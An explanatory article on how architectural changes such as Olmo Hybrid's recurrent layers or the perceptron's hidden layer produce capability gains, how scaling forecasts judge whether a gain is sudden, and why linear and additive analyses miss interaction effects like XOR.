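# Sudden capability gains from architectural changes and how evaluators can forecast them

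## What counts as an architectural change and a sudden gain

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers it learns in training rather than from rules a programmer writes. Training does not change its architecture, which consists of the layers, the connections between them, and the operation each layer performs. Most architectural changes somewhat reduce the compute needed to train a model. A few have let networks compute things that earlier networks could not compute at any size, or learn tasks with a small fraction of the compute previously needed.

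Those few matter to evaluators, who test AI models for dangerous or otherwise important abilities. Evaluators plan their tests using forecasts, which are usually based on models with the old structure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the planning problem that arises when an ability appears abruptly while overall performance improves steadily, and notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

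### Networks, loss and scaling

A network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it acquires in training. Each weight is the strength of one connection. If an artificial neuron receives the values 3 and 2 along connections with weights 0.5 and −1, it adds 3 × 0.5 and 2 × −1 to get −0.5, then applies a fixed rule such as "replace anything negative with zero". A layer is a set of neurons that operate in parallel, and its outputs become the next layer's inputs.

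A language model is a network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. Training loss is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it one eighth has a loss of 2.08. For comparisons, researchers usually use validation loss, which is the same quantity measured on text kept out of training.

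Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated it at about six operations per weight for each token of training text. Training a model with 7 billion weights on 5.5 trillion tokens therefore takes about 2.3 × 10²³ operations.

The same paper popularized scaling forecasts by finding that loss falls along a power law as models grow. Every doubling of the number of weights multiplies the loss by the same factor, about 0.95. Halving the loss by adding weights alone would take roughly 9,000 times as many. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line, which is easy to extend, perhaps beyond the range where it holds. The slope can differ between experimental regimes, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory,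 treats the law as a local empirical model and not as a theorem.

A fuller version separates the size of the model from the amount of text. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, fitted it to several architectures:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The exponents α and β set how fast the two fractions shrink as N and D grow, and the coefficients A and B set their scale. If β is 0.22, training on ten times as many tokens cuts the last term by about 40%, whatever the value of B.

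Two operations, attention and recurrence, come up often below. Attention is the central operation of the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. It scores each token against the tokens before it and blends in information from the best matches. It is good at recall. For example, if a computer program lists a few hundred bits and later needs number 36, attention can fetch that entry directly. Recurrence carries a fixed-size memory through the text and updates it at every token. Some recurrent layers are good at state tracking, such as following which cup hides the ball through a long series of swaps.

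Each operation's strength comes with a drawback. In the comparison by Merrill and colleagues, one full attention layer stores 512 MiB for a text of about 32,000 tokens, whereas their recurrent layer stores about 1 MiB however long the text gets. The small memory saves resources but cannot hold everything. Hybrid models combine the two kinds of layer to get both abilities.

### Separating architecture from everything else

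Olmo Hybrid is a good example of an architectural change because little else changed. The Allen Institute for AI already had a transformer, Olmo 3. Merrill and colleagues replaced three quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, a kind of linear RNN (a network that updates its fixed-size memory by a linear rule). They kept the data and training settings close to the old ones, but the two models don't match exactly. For example, the new model has 7.0 billion weights and Olmo 3 has 6.8 billion. They also trained families of smaller models, from 60 million to 1 billion weights, with identical data and optimiser settings, so a difference in loss between those families is hard to attribute to anything except the architecture.

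Few comparisons between commercial models are this clean, because developers can also improve the data or change the training method. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cite estimates, which they consider highly uncertain, that better data selection cuts the compute needed by up to a factor of three. Since OpenAI's o1, developers have also trained language models to reason at length before answering. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) attributes much of the recent growth in capability to that change, so its model of progress treats reasoning separately from the base model.

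A third possibility is a larger inference budget, meaning more computation when the model answers. The International AI Safety Report's example of an abrupt jump roughly fits this category. Language models became sharply better at adding large numbers when users prompted them to work step by step. The models wrote out more intermediate text, but their architecture did not change.

The harness, the software around a model during a test, can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets it carry forward notes of its own choosing, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*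 (2026) described a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

This confused much of the reporting. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run on the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large gain, but about 37 of the advertised 92 points came from the harness. A bigger reasoning budget was not responsible for those points, since Astra still scored 96.7% in the more generous harness with reasoning effort set to none.

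It makes more sense to count adding layers as scale than as an architectural change, even though it alters the network's structure, because existing scaling laws already cover it. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's proportions have little effect on its loss once the number of weights is fixed. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrow one with 48. A very small edit to an operation, however, can be an architectural change. For example, one of the most consequential choices in Olmo Hybrid is a factor of two in the rule that updates the recurrent memory.

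Researchers also differ in how they separate architecture from training. Gundlach and colleagues use "algorithm" for both architecture and training recipe, so their totals for algorithmic progress include gains from both. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the news site Transformer, reports that some researchers who doubt that scaling is enough blame the structure of language models, while others blame the way developers train them. When structure and training change in the same release, a better score cannot settle that disagreement. Settling it takes an ablation, an experiment that reverts one component and leaves the rest in place.

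### Sudden relative to a forecast

A gain is sudden if the result beats the forecast made from earlier systems by more than the forecast's stated margin of error. If the forecast and its margin weren't written down in advance, there is no fact about whether the gain was sudden.

In *Olmo Hybrid*, for example, the finished 7-billion-weight hybrid reached a loss of 2.136. The scaling law fitted to small transformers gives 2.16 for the comparable transformer, which trained on slightly more text. The law fitted to small hybrids gives 2.142. A forecaster might have allowed an error of 0.5%, somewhat more than the transformer law's 0.28% error on the real Olmo 3 of that size. A more cautious forecaster might have allowed 1.69%, the same law's error on the larger Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights.

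| Forecast | Predicted loss | Stated error | Range | A loss of 2.136 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From small transformers | 2.16 | 0.5% | 2.149 to 2.171 | sudden |
| From small transformers | 2.16 | 1.69% | 2.123 to 2.197 | expected |
| From small hybrids | 2.142 | 0.5% | 2.131 to 2.153 | expected |

The result is the same in every row, though the margins are illustrative because nobody registered them before the training run. The choice of margin matters, since one that is too wide is useless. Merrill and colleagues also computed a 95% interval for a compute-optimal transformer at 10²³ operations, somewhat less than half of what the 7-billion-weight run used, and it runs from 2.00 to 2.23. With an interval that wide, even a far better architecture would count as expected. If the margin is too narrow, ordinary noise will trigger an alarm.

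The last row also shows that a sudden gain can be foreseeable. A forecast based only on transformers would have been wrong by about 1%, several times the law's error on the comparable transformer, but training a few small hybrids would have made it nearly right. This difference is much of the practical case for forecasting architectural gains, because small versions of a new architecture usually exist before large ones.

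*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, uses another definition. It calls an advance a discontinuity when it pushes some measure substantially above the extrapolation of its past trend. It gives the size of the jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. The 2007 jump in chess programs, for example, was worth a bit over five years. Years are easy to grasp, but they depend on how one draws the earlier trend, which AI Impacts acknowledges takes judgement. Measured progress in language models also depends on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can display exponential progress relative to one reference algorithm and none relative to another.

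### Representation, learning cost and score

A "better" architecture can mean one that can represent more functions, one that learns with less data or compute, or one that scores higher on a test. The first property, expressivity, is the range of functions a network could compute under some setting of its weights. A perceptron with no hidden layer, for example, cannot compute "one or the other but not both", whatever its weights. The second, learning efficiency, concerns how much data or compute training needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers often express an improvement in it as a compute-equivalent gain, which is 2 if a new method needs half the compute. The third, a score, is a model's result on a particular test under a particular harness. Any of these can change while the others stay roughly the same.

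The factor of two in Olmo Hybrid's update rule allows a recurrent layer to swap two stored values, which it otherwise cannot do. Merrill and colleagues trained small hybrids with and without the factor on a task that requires following a sequence of updates to variables. The version with the factor stayed near-perfect at 128 updates, while the version without it fell to 36%. On ordinary text, however, the two versions showed very similar scaling trends. Theory and the synthetic task both suggest that the factor changed what the model could represent, but it barely changed how efficiently the model learned to predict text. This finding fits poorly with their theory, which links better scaling to greater expressivity, and they concede that some other property of the recurrent layers may explain part of the hybrid's advantage.

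A model can also learn with less compute or data while the set of functions it can represent stays fixed. Changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, does not change the architecture or the functions it can compute. Gundlach and colleagues still measured a compute saving of less than twofold from the choice of optimiser. The saving from a single architectural change varies with the measure used. Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer. On six other benchmarks, the saving ranged from 19% to 58%.

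Of the three, scores are the least reliable guide to the others. The ARC-AGI-3 results above moved by 37 points with no change to the model. A score can also fall while the loss improves. At the end of the main phase of training, Olmo Hybrid had the lower loss and did better in mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but worse in coding (17.1 against 19.6). A further phase of training on selected data then put it slightly ahead in coding too. An evaluator who tested only coding, and only before that further phase, would have concluded that the new architecture was worse.

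Researchers disagree about how common this is. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) observes that some task scores rise with scale while others plateau or get worse, even where validation loss follows a smooth curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that scores in existing data closely followed a linear scaling trend in only 39% of cases. But *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simple power law describes the logarithm of accuracy well on several popular benchmarks, in models of up to 17 billion weights.

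These results conflict less than they seem to. The simple law of Krajewski and colleagues holds for a fixed ratio of training tokens to weights, and Lourie and colleagues found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment can alter the trend completely. A new architecture could also do this, so a score forecast that worked for the old one deserves less trust than a loss forecast. Tests that give no credit below some threshold are another reason for caution, because they can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump.

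An evaluator facing a new architecture therefore starts by working out what the architecture can represent, then checks whether ordinary training produces the new ability. If it does, the evaluator measures whether the advantage grows with scale, and only then estimates the effect on task scores. Before deciding when to test and how much margin to leave, the evaluator checks that estimate against the record of past architectural changes, most of which brought modest gains.

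## The perceptron, its limits and the hidden layer

The perceptron is the oldest case in which one can work out exactly what an architecture can represent. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed it in 1957 as a network that learns to sort patterns into classes. If its inputs feed straight into a single output unit, it cannot compute some very simple functions, however long it trains. Researchers knew by the early 1960s that adding a layer of units in between removes that limit, but they had no practical way to train the extra layer. Such a method came into wide use more than twenty years later.

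### Rosenblatt's perceptron

*The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) described a network with three kinds of unit. Sensory units form an artificial retina, and each is either on or off. Each association unit receives positive and negative signals from a random set of sensory units and fires if their total reaches a threshold. Response units add up the signals from the association units and give the machine's answer. The Mark I, a hardware version that Rosenblatt's team tested in 1959, had 400 light sensors, 512 association units and 8 response units.

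Training changes only the last set of weights. In the basic version that Rosenblatt analysed in *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), the weights between the sensory and association units never change. The training procedure adjusts the machine only when it answers wrongly, shifting the weight of every active association unit by the same amount towards the right answer. People call the perceptron "single-layer" because it has one layer of trained weights, although it has three layers of units. The association units form what researchers now call a hidden layer, a layer between input and output, but training cannot improve them.

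Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the trainable weights sorts every pattern in a set correctly, this procedure will find such a setting after finitely many corrections. This holds for any starting weights and any order of the patterns, as long as each pattern keeps recurring. The last layer could therefore be trained whenever a solution existed.

Whether a solution exists depends on the association units. Rosenblatt showed that with enough of them there is always a solution. In one construction, each possible pattern has its own association unit, with a weight of +1 from every sensor that is on in the pattern, −1 from every sensor that is off, and a threshold equal to the number of sensors that are on. Any other pattern turns off at least one sensor that should be on or turns on at least one that should be off, so the total falls below the threshold and the unit stays off. The response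 unit can then give each pattern whichever answer the task requires. But a retina of 400 sensors has about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ possible patterns, and Rosenblatt considered the construction of little practical use. He also proved that when there are more patterns than association units, at least one way of sorting the patterns has no solution. The Mark I had 512 association units, so 513 patterns would be enough.

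The first publicity for the perceptron ignored such limits. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a press event in July 1958 at which a simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of its field, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which funded the work, expected later versions to walk, talk and be conscious. But the perceptron measured similarity by how much two figures overlapped on the retina, so it could not have told squares from triangles of similar size if both had appeared at random on either side. The result was real, but it was a test of position and gave almost no evidence about whether the perceptron could recognize shapes.

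### Why one threshold unit cannot compute XOR

Exclusive or (XOR) is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a single unit receives the inputs x₁ and x₂ directly, with weights w₁ and w₂, and outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ. To compute XOR, the unit has to meet four requirements.

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | θ ≥ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
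| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle requirements gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least zero, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last row, so no weights work, and more data or longer training cannot help. Geometrically, the four inputs are the corners of a square, and the unit draws one straight line across it. XOR needs two opposite corners on one side of the line and the other two on the other side, which no straight line can achieve.

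Two hidden units solve the XOR problem. One computes OR by firing when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, and the other computes AND by firing when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5. The output unit subtracts the AND unit's output from the OR unit's and fires when the result exceeds 0.5.

| x₁ | x₂ | OR unit | AND unit | OR − AND | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
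| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output unit is still an ordinary threshold unit and still draws a straight line, but the hidden layer has moved the points. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both arrive as "OR on, AND off", so a line can now separate that one point from the other two.

The thresholds in the hidden units are essential to this. If the hidden units passed on plain weighted sums, the output would be another weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, and the proof above would apply again. Rosenblatt's machine could therefore compute XOR, but only if its random wiring happened to supply suitable association units, because training could use such units but not create them.

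### What Minsky and Papert proved

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what these machines can compute. They allowed each fixed unit to compute any yes-or-no function of its inputs, and asked what happens if each unit is connected to only part of the retina. Without some such restriction the question would be trivial, because a unit connected to the whole retina could compute the final answer by itself.

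A predicate is a yes-or-no question about a pattern. Its order is the smallest number k such that a perceptron can answer it using only fixed units that each see at most k inputs. OR has order 1, and XOR has order 2. Minsky and Papert's best-known theorem concerns parity, the question of whether the number of inputs that are on is odd. For n inputs, parity has order n, so at least one unit must see every input. The proof has four steps:

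1. Any yes-or-no function of k inputs is a sum of products, each containing at most k of the inputs. XOR, for example, equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. A perceptron of order k can therefore do all its work with products of k or fewer inputs.
2. Parity does not depend on which inputs are on, only on how many. If one set of weights computes it, so does every version with the inputs shuffled, and so does the average of all those versions. In the average, all products of the same size have the same weight.
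3. If m inputs are on, the number of products of size j that equal 1 is the number of ways to choose j things from m. That is a polynomial in m of degree j. The perceptron's total is therefore a polynomial in m of degree at most k.
4. The total has to be above the threshold for every odd m and not above it for every even m. As m runs from 0 to n, it must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross a given level at most k times, so k must be at least n.

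Adding units does not overcome this limit. In the Mark I, each sensor could feed at most 40 association units, so the average association unit saw no more than about 31 of the 400 sensors. An evenly wired machine of that kind could not compute the parity of its retina even with a billion association units.

If hidden units can see every input, however, a network can compute the parity of n inputs with only n of them. The first unit fires if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are on, and so on, and their output weights alternate between +1 and −1. The total is 1 for odd counts and 0 for even ones. The OR and AND units above are this construction for n = 2. The theorem therefore applies to networks with one layer of local, fixed units, not to hidden layers in general.

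Minsky and Papert also studied connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece, and showed that its order grows without limit as the retina grows. One version of the argument, which they credit to the computer scientist David Huffman, turns parity problems into drawings, so a local perceptron that could judge connectedness could also judge parity. They found that, among properties that don't change when a figure is stretched or bent, units of bounded size can handle only those that depend solely on the number of pieces minus the number of holes. That number is 1 for both a single disc and a disc beside a ring (two pieces with one hole), so a perceptron limited in this way cannot tell them apart.

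### The missing training method

Before *Perceptrons* was published, researchers knew that layered neural networks could compute XOR. The common account that the book revealed neural networks cannot compute XOR, and that the layered solution was discovered later, is therefore wrong on both points. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 how networks of threshold units could carry out logical operations, and Rosenblatt's existence proof appeared seven years before *Perceptrons*. Minsky and Papert noted in the book itself that one could build a universal computer entirely from such units. A reviewer, H. D. Block, objected in 1970 that they had studied a severely limited class of machines under a title that suggested something broader.

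Nobody had a good way to train the hidden layer. Rosenblatt explained that the trainer knows what the response unit should have done, but not whether a given association unit should have fired. He proved that a fixed rule using only the information available at each unit can fail even when a solution exists. His example has two sensors, two association units and two response units, and all weights start out equal. The association units then always behave alike, so they receive the same corrections and can never take on the different roles the task requires.

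Rosenblatt's remedy was a random procedure he called "back-propagating error correction". If an association unit is on and contributing to a wrong answer, the procedure pushes it towards off with some probability. If a unit is off but would have helped, the procedure pushes it towards on with another probability. It also occasionally pushes other inactive units towards on, so that the network doesn't lose them permanently. Rosenblatt proved that, with bounded output weights, this procedure finds a solution with probability 1 whenever one exists, but the proof gives no useful limit on how long it takes.

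The simulations gave mixed results. Carl Kesler, a programmer on the project, trained small perceptrons to distinguish horizontal from vertical bars. With 20 association units and 40 bars to classify, many of the networks would probably have had no solution with fixed hidden weights. Training the hidden weights made little difference when each association unit had only 4 inputs. When each unit had 50 inputs, training them raised performance above that of the 4-input machines. If the probabilities of change were too high and the thresholds too low, the hidden units kept changing while the output weights were still adapting to them, and the machine learned more slowly than one with a fixed hidden layer.

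Other groups worked on the same problem without solving it, and Minsky and Papert doubted that a solution would be worth much. They wrote in 1969 that extending perceptrons to many layers would probably be "sterile", and presented this as an intuitive judgement for others to confirm or reject. In a 1971 report to their funders, they again expected little from a kind of machine with a hidden layer, though they admitted that almost nothing was known about what such machines could compute. They had extended a proven limit to an architecture for which they had no proof, and their forecast turned out to be wrong.

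### Did the book cause the fall in funding?

Research on neural networks shrank sharply in the 1970s, and many histories blame Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*. Minsky and Papert did want to redirect the field. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 neural network groups were seeking money for bigger machines but did not seem to be getting anywhere, and that he and Papert then set out to establish what the machines could do. Papert (1988) complained that the standard history had given him a role in a "romantic story", but conceded that there was some hostility behind the research and that he and Minsky thought the field was wasting funds (quoted in Olazaran).

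The dates make it hard to hold the book mainly responsible. In 1963 the editors of the most important early collection of papers on artificial intelligence left out neural networks and called their progress "barely discernible". They favoured symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. By the mid-1960s, according to Olazaran, two of the leading neural network groups were in serious difficulty. Bernard Widrow's group moved into adaptive filters and antennas, where its methods worked well, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute switched to a robotics project based on symbolic AI. Funding was also already going elsewhere. The US defence research agency ARPA could award millions of dollars, but by the mid-1960s the head of its computing office openly criticized perceptrons. Rosenblatt relied on the much smaller Office of Naval Research programme, which had committed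 $108,000 to his group for 1962.

This does not clear Minsky and Papert entirely, because their arguments were circulating long before the book. Minsky had debated Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s, and the early researchers whom Olazaran interviewed confirmed that the criticism had done damage by the mid-1960s. Those interviews took place more than twenty years after the events, and some of the interviewees had been on the losing side. Olazaran describes the book as a final push in a crisis already well advanced. In a 1996 article, Olazaran adds that the official reading of the debate, that neural networks had reached a dead end, was itself a product of symbolic AI's institutional rise.

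In 1988, Minsky and Papert argued that work had slowed because nobody could assign credit to hidden units any better than Rosenblatt had, and because perceptrons could not represent the knowledge that many problems require. The point about credit fits the technical record well. Their 1969 book, *Perceptrons*, seems most likely to have hastened a decline that had other causes, and to have helped prolong it. We cannot know how much funding would have survived without it.

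### How backpropagation made hidden layers trainable

Gradient descent calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It does not work with hard thresholds, because a slight change to a hidden weight usually does not change whether the unit fires, which leaves no slope to follow. Replacing the threshold with a smooth curve solves this. One such curve is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1.

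Suppose hidden unit j has output hⱼ and a connection of weight vⱼ to an output unit. The output unit gives y when the correct answer is t, and the error is ½(y − t)². Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus, starting at the output and working back:

$$\delta = (y-t)\,y(1-y), \qquad \delta_j = \delta\, v_j\, h_j(1-h_j)$$

Here δ is the rate at which the error changes with the total input to the output unit, and δⱼ is the same rate for hidden unit j. The weight from input xᵢ to hidden unit j changes by −ηδⱼxᵢ, where η is a small step size. If y is 0.7, t is 0, vⱼ is 2 and hⱼ is 0.6, then δ is 0.147 and δⱼ is about 0.071. With a step size of 0.5, each weight to hidden unit j from an input of 1 falls by about 0.035.

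Backpropagation calculates whether raising or lowering a hidden unit's output would reduce the error, and by how much, so no one has to decide whether the unit should have fired. Rosenblatt's procedure pushed down units that were causing an error and pushed up units that would have corrected it, which already moved them in the same direction as backpropagation would. But it had no measure of how much each unit mattered and relied on chance instead. Random starting weights also break the symmetry in his counterexample. A single backward pass gives the slope of the error for every weight, while testing the weights one at a time would take a separate run of the network for each.

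The mathematics of backpropagation existed long before neural network researchers adopted it. Engineers in control theory used closely related calculations in the early 1960s. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the general method for computing derivatives backwards through a calculation in 1970, with no reference to neural networks. Paul Werbos described its use for training network-like models in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard, which few people read. David Parker and Yann LeCun each arrived at a version in the mid-1980s.

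David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams brought back-propagation to wide attention in 1986 with *Learning Representations by Back-propagating Errors*. One of their networks, with two hidden units, learned to recognize whether a row of six inputs was symmetrical about its centre. No single input is evidence for or against symmetry, so the network had to form useful hidden units by itself. Rumelhart and his colleagues concluded that Minsky and Papert had been too pessimistic about learning in layered machines.

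Minsky and Papert replied in the 1988 expanded edition of their book that little of significance had changed since 1969. They predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would fail to scale up because training would get stuck in poor solutions, need enormous weights, or take too long. They expected intelligence to require many specialized mechanisms instead of one uniform network. It was reasonable to doubt that success with six inputs would carry over to hard problems, and very deep networks did prove difficult to train until later changes to their structure. But the general prediction about scaling has failed, since developers now use gradient descent with backpropagation to train large language models with billions of weights.

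### What universal approximation leaves out

Soon after backpropagation spread, George Cybenko, Kurt Hornik and others proved theorems about what a network with one hidden layer can represent. In a typical version, f is any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and ε is any margin of error above zero. There is then some number N of hidden units, with suitable weights, such that for every input x in the set

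$$\left|\,f(x)-\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\right|<\varepsilon$$

The theorem guarantees that the network exists but gives no useful estimate of how large N must be. Rosenblatt's construction, with an association unit for every pattern, provides a similar guarantee for binary inputs, and it needed 10¹²⁰ units for a modest retina.

Rosenblatt saw that this kind of universality did not make a perceptron practical for every task. A perceptron with enough association units could already produce any response, so he reasoned that more elaborate networks could not add new kinds of response, only improve speed, economy and the ability to generalize. His example was adding a million digits. A perceptron with a separate unit for every possible sequence needs 10^1,000,000 units, while a machine that reads one digit at a time and keeps a running total needs only about 10⁸ states.

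That comparison understates what a perceptron with a hidden layer can do. Nine million hidden units would also be enough, if each checked whether the total had reached a certain value. But each unit would need a connection to all million digits, which makes nine trillion connections for a task that a person can do with pencil and paper. Both designs can represent the function, but only the one with a running total is practical. An evaluator therefore learns little from the fact that an architecture is universal, and much more from what it can compute at a realistic size.

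The theorems also don't establish whether training will find the right weights, how many examples it will need, or how the network will behave on inputs it has not seen. Rosenblatt noted that a large enough perceptron could learn to reproduce a digital computer's output for every program in its training set but would probably fail on the first program left out, because it would have learned the answers without the computer's logic.

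Rosenblatt's proof that networks with a hidden layer could represent any classification came 24 years before the 1986 paper, which shows how long the gap between representing and learning can last. For most of that time, a forecaster who looked only at what researchers had managed to train would have seen repeated failure and might have blamed the architecture. The failures were evidence about the training methods of the day, and fairly weak evidence after the mid-1960s, when few people were still trying. A forecaster who relied on the proof alone would have expected the ability decades too early.

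A proof that a new architecture can represent an ability gives evaluators a reason to look for that ability, but it doesn't show when the ability will appear. If nobody has yet trained even a small version to do the task, evaluators should watch for new training methods, since a better one could produce the ability without further changes to the architecture.

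## Why linear analyses miss the gain

Many forecasting methods are linear analyses, which predict an outcome by adding separate effects or extending a straight line. Adding a hidden layer is a good test of these methods because its effect on XOR is known exactly. A single threshold unit cannot compute XOR, but adding two hidden units makes it easy, so if a method forecasts no gain, the method is at fault.

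### Regression on XOR and parity

Linear regression finds the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b that minimize the squared error between w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and the outcome y. If the inputs are uncorrelated, an input gets a nonzero weight only if its covariance with the outcome is nonzero. Covariance is the average of (input minus its mean) times (outcome minus its mean). In XOR, when the four cases are equally common, both inputs and the output have a mean of 0.5.

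| x₁ | x₂ | y | (x₁ − 0.5)(y − 0.5) | (x₂ − 0.5)(y − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Both columns sum to zero, so both weights are zero and the best linear fit is the constant 0.5. A programming exercise, *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks*, gets the same answer numerically. The regression explains none of the variance, even though the two inputs together completely determine the outcome.

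Adding the product x₁x₂ to the regression gives a perfect fit, y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, and changes the weights on x₁ and x₂ from 0 to 1. An analyst who had discarded both inputs after the first regression because neither seemed to matter would never have tried their product.

Parity, which is whether the sum of the bits is odd or even, extends the problem to any number of inputs. If n bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, knowing n − 1 of them gives no information about the parity, because the last bit is as likely to make the sum odd as even. With 20 bits, a regression with a constant and every product of up to 19 inputs has 1,048,575 terms and explains none of the variance in parity, but adding the product of all 20 inputs explains all of it.

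*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies sparse parity, a version of the problem in which the answer depends on only k of the n bits and the learner has to discover which ones. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so a guess that includes two of three relevant bits does no better than a guess that includes none. With 50 bits and 3 relevant ones, there are 19,600 possible triples, and the 19,599 wrong ones give no hint of the right one.

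The correlations are exactly zero only because the bits are balanced. If each input to XOR is 1 in 60% of cases, a linear regression explains about 8% of the variance. An analyst could see from this that the inputs matter, but the linear fit is still a very poor approximation to the rule. Small imbalances like this are important for training, as the experiments below show.

### Stacked linear layers

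A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights W and adds constants b. If a network has two such layers with nothing nonlinear between them, its output is

$$W_2(W_1x+b_1)+b_2=(W_2W_1)x+(W_2b_1+b_2)$$

Two linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂, applied in that order, are equivalent to a single linear layer with weights W₂W₁. The same is true for any number of layers, as Fleuret notes in *Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, a lecture on network design. A stack of 100 linear layers, each with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, has 100 million connection weights but can compute only what one layer with a million weights can. A stack with a narrow layer in the middle may compute even less, since that layer restricts what can pass through.

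In the two-unit solution to XOR, the output unit subtracts the AND unit's output from the OR unit's. If an analyst replaces both hidden units with their weighted sums, the subtraction becomes (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), which is 1 for every input. This linear approximation keeps the connections but discards the output's dependence on the input. An analyst who treats the hidden units as linear will therefore predict that a hidden layer adds no expressivity.

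Linear layers do change how a network learns, however. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the correct product is 1. If both weights start at 0.01 and are trained by gradient descent on the squared error, the product p grows at the rate 2p(1 − p). It takes about 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 and then only 2.2 more to reach 0.9, because each weight hardly affects the output until the other has grown. A single weight starting near zero would pass 0.1 after about 0.1 units. A sudden fall in training loss is therefore not proof that the architecture can represent something new.

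### Testing one change at a time

Researchers often add a component to a baseline, record the improvement, then return to the baseline and try another. If they add up the separate improvements to forecast the combined effect, they assume that the components don't interact. This assumption fails for XOR. When both inputs start at 0, changing either one to 1 raises the output by 1, so the forecast for changing both is 2, but the actual output is 0.

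Suppose one component is a hidden layer that mixes the inputs and the other is a nonlinear function. Without the hidden layer, the nonlinear function can act only on each input separately. This doesn't help, because each input is either 0 or 1, and a linear function can match any nonlinear one at two points. The table gives the share of the variance in XOR that the best weights explain when the output is a plain weighted sum.

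| | Without the nonlinear function | With the nonlinear function |
|---|---|---|
| Without a hidden layer | 0% | 0% |
| With a hidden layer | 0% | 100% |

The interaction is the result with both components, minus the results with each one alone, plus the result with neither. Here it is 100 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 100 points, the entire gain. If the output unit applies a threshold and the score is the share of correct answers, each of the three zeros becomes 75%, because one straight line can classify three of the four cases correctly. The additive forecast is then 75%, but the network with both components scores 100%.

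Adding up the losses from ablations of the finished network, by contrast, overestimates the gain. Removing the hidden layer lowers the score by 100 points, and so does removing the nonlinear function, so the losses add up to 200 points when the total gain was only 100. Both calculations use correct test results, but neither gives a component a value that holds in other combinations.

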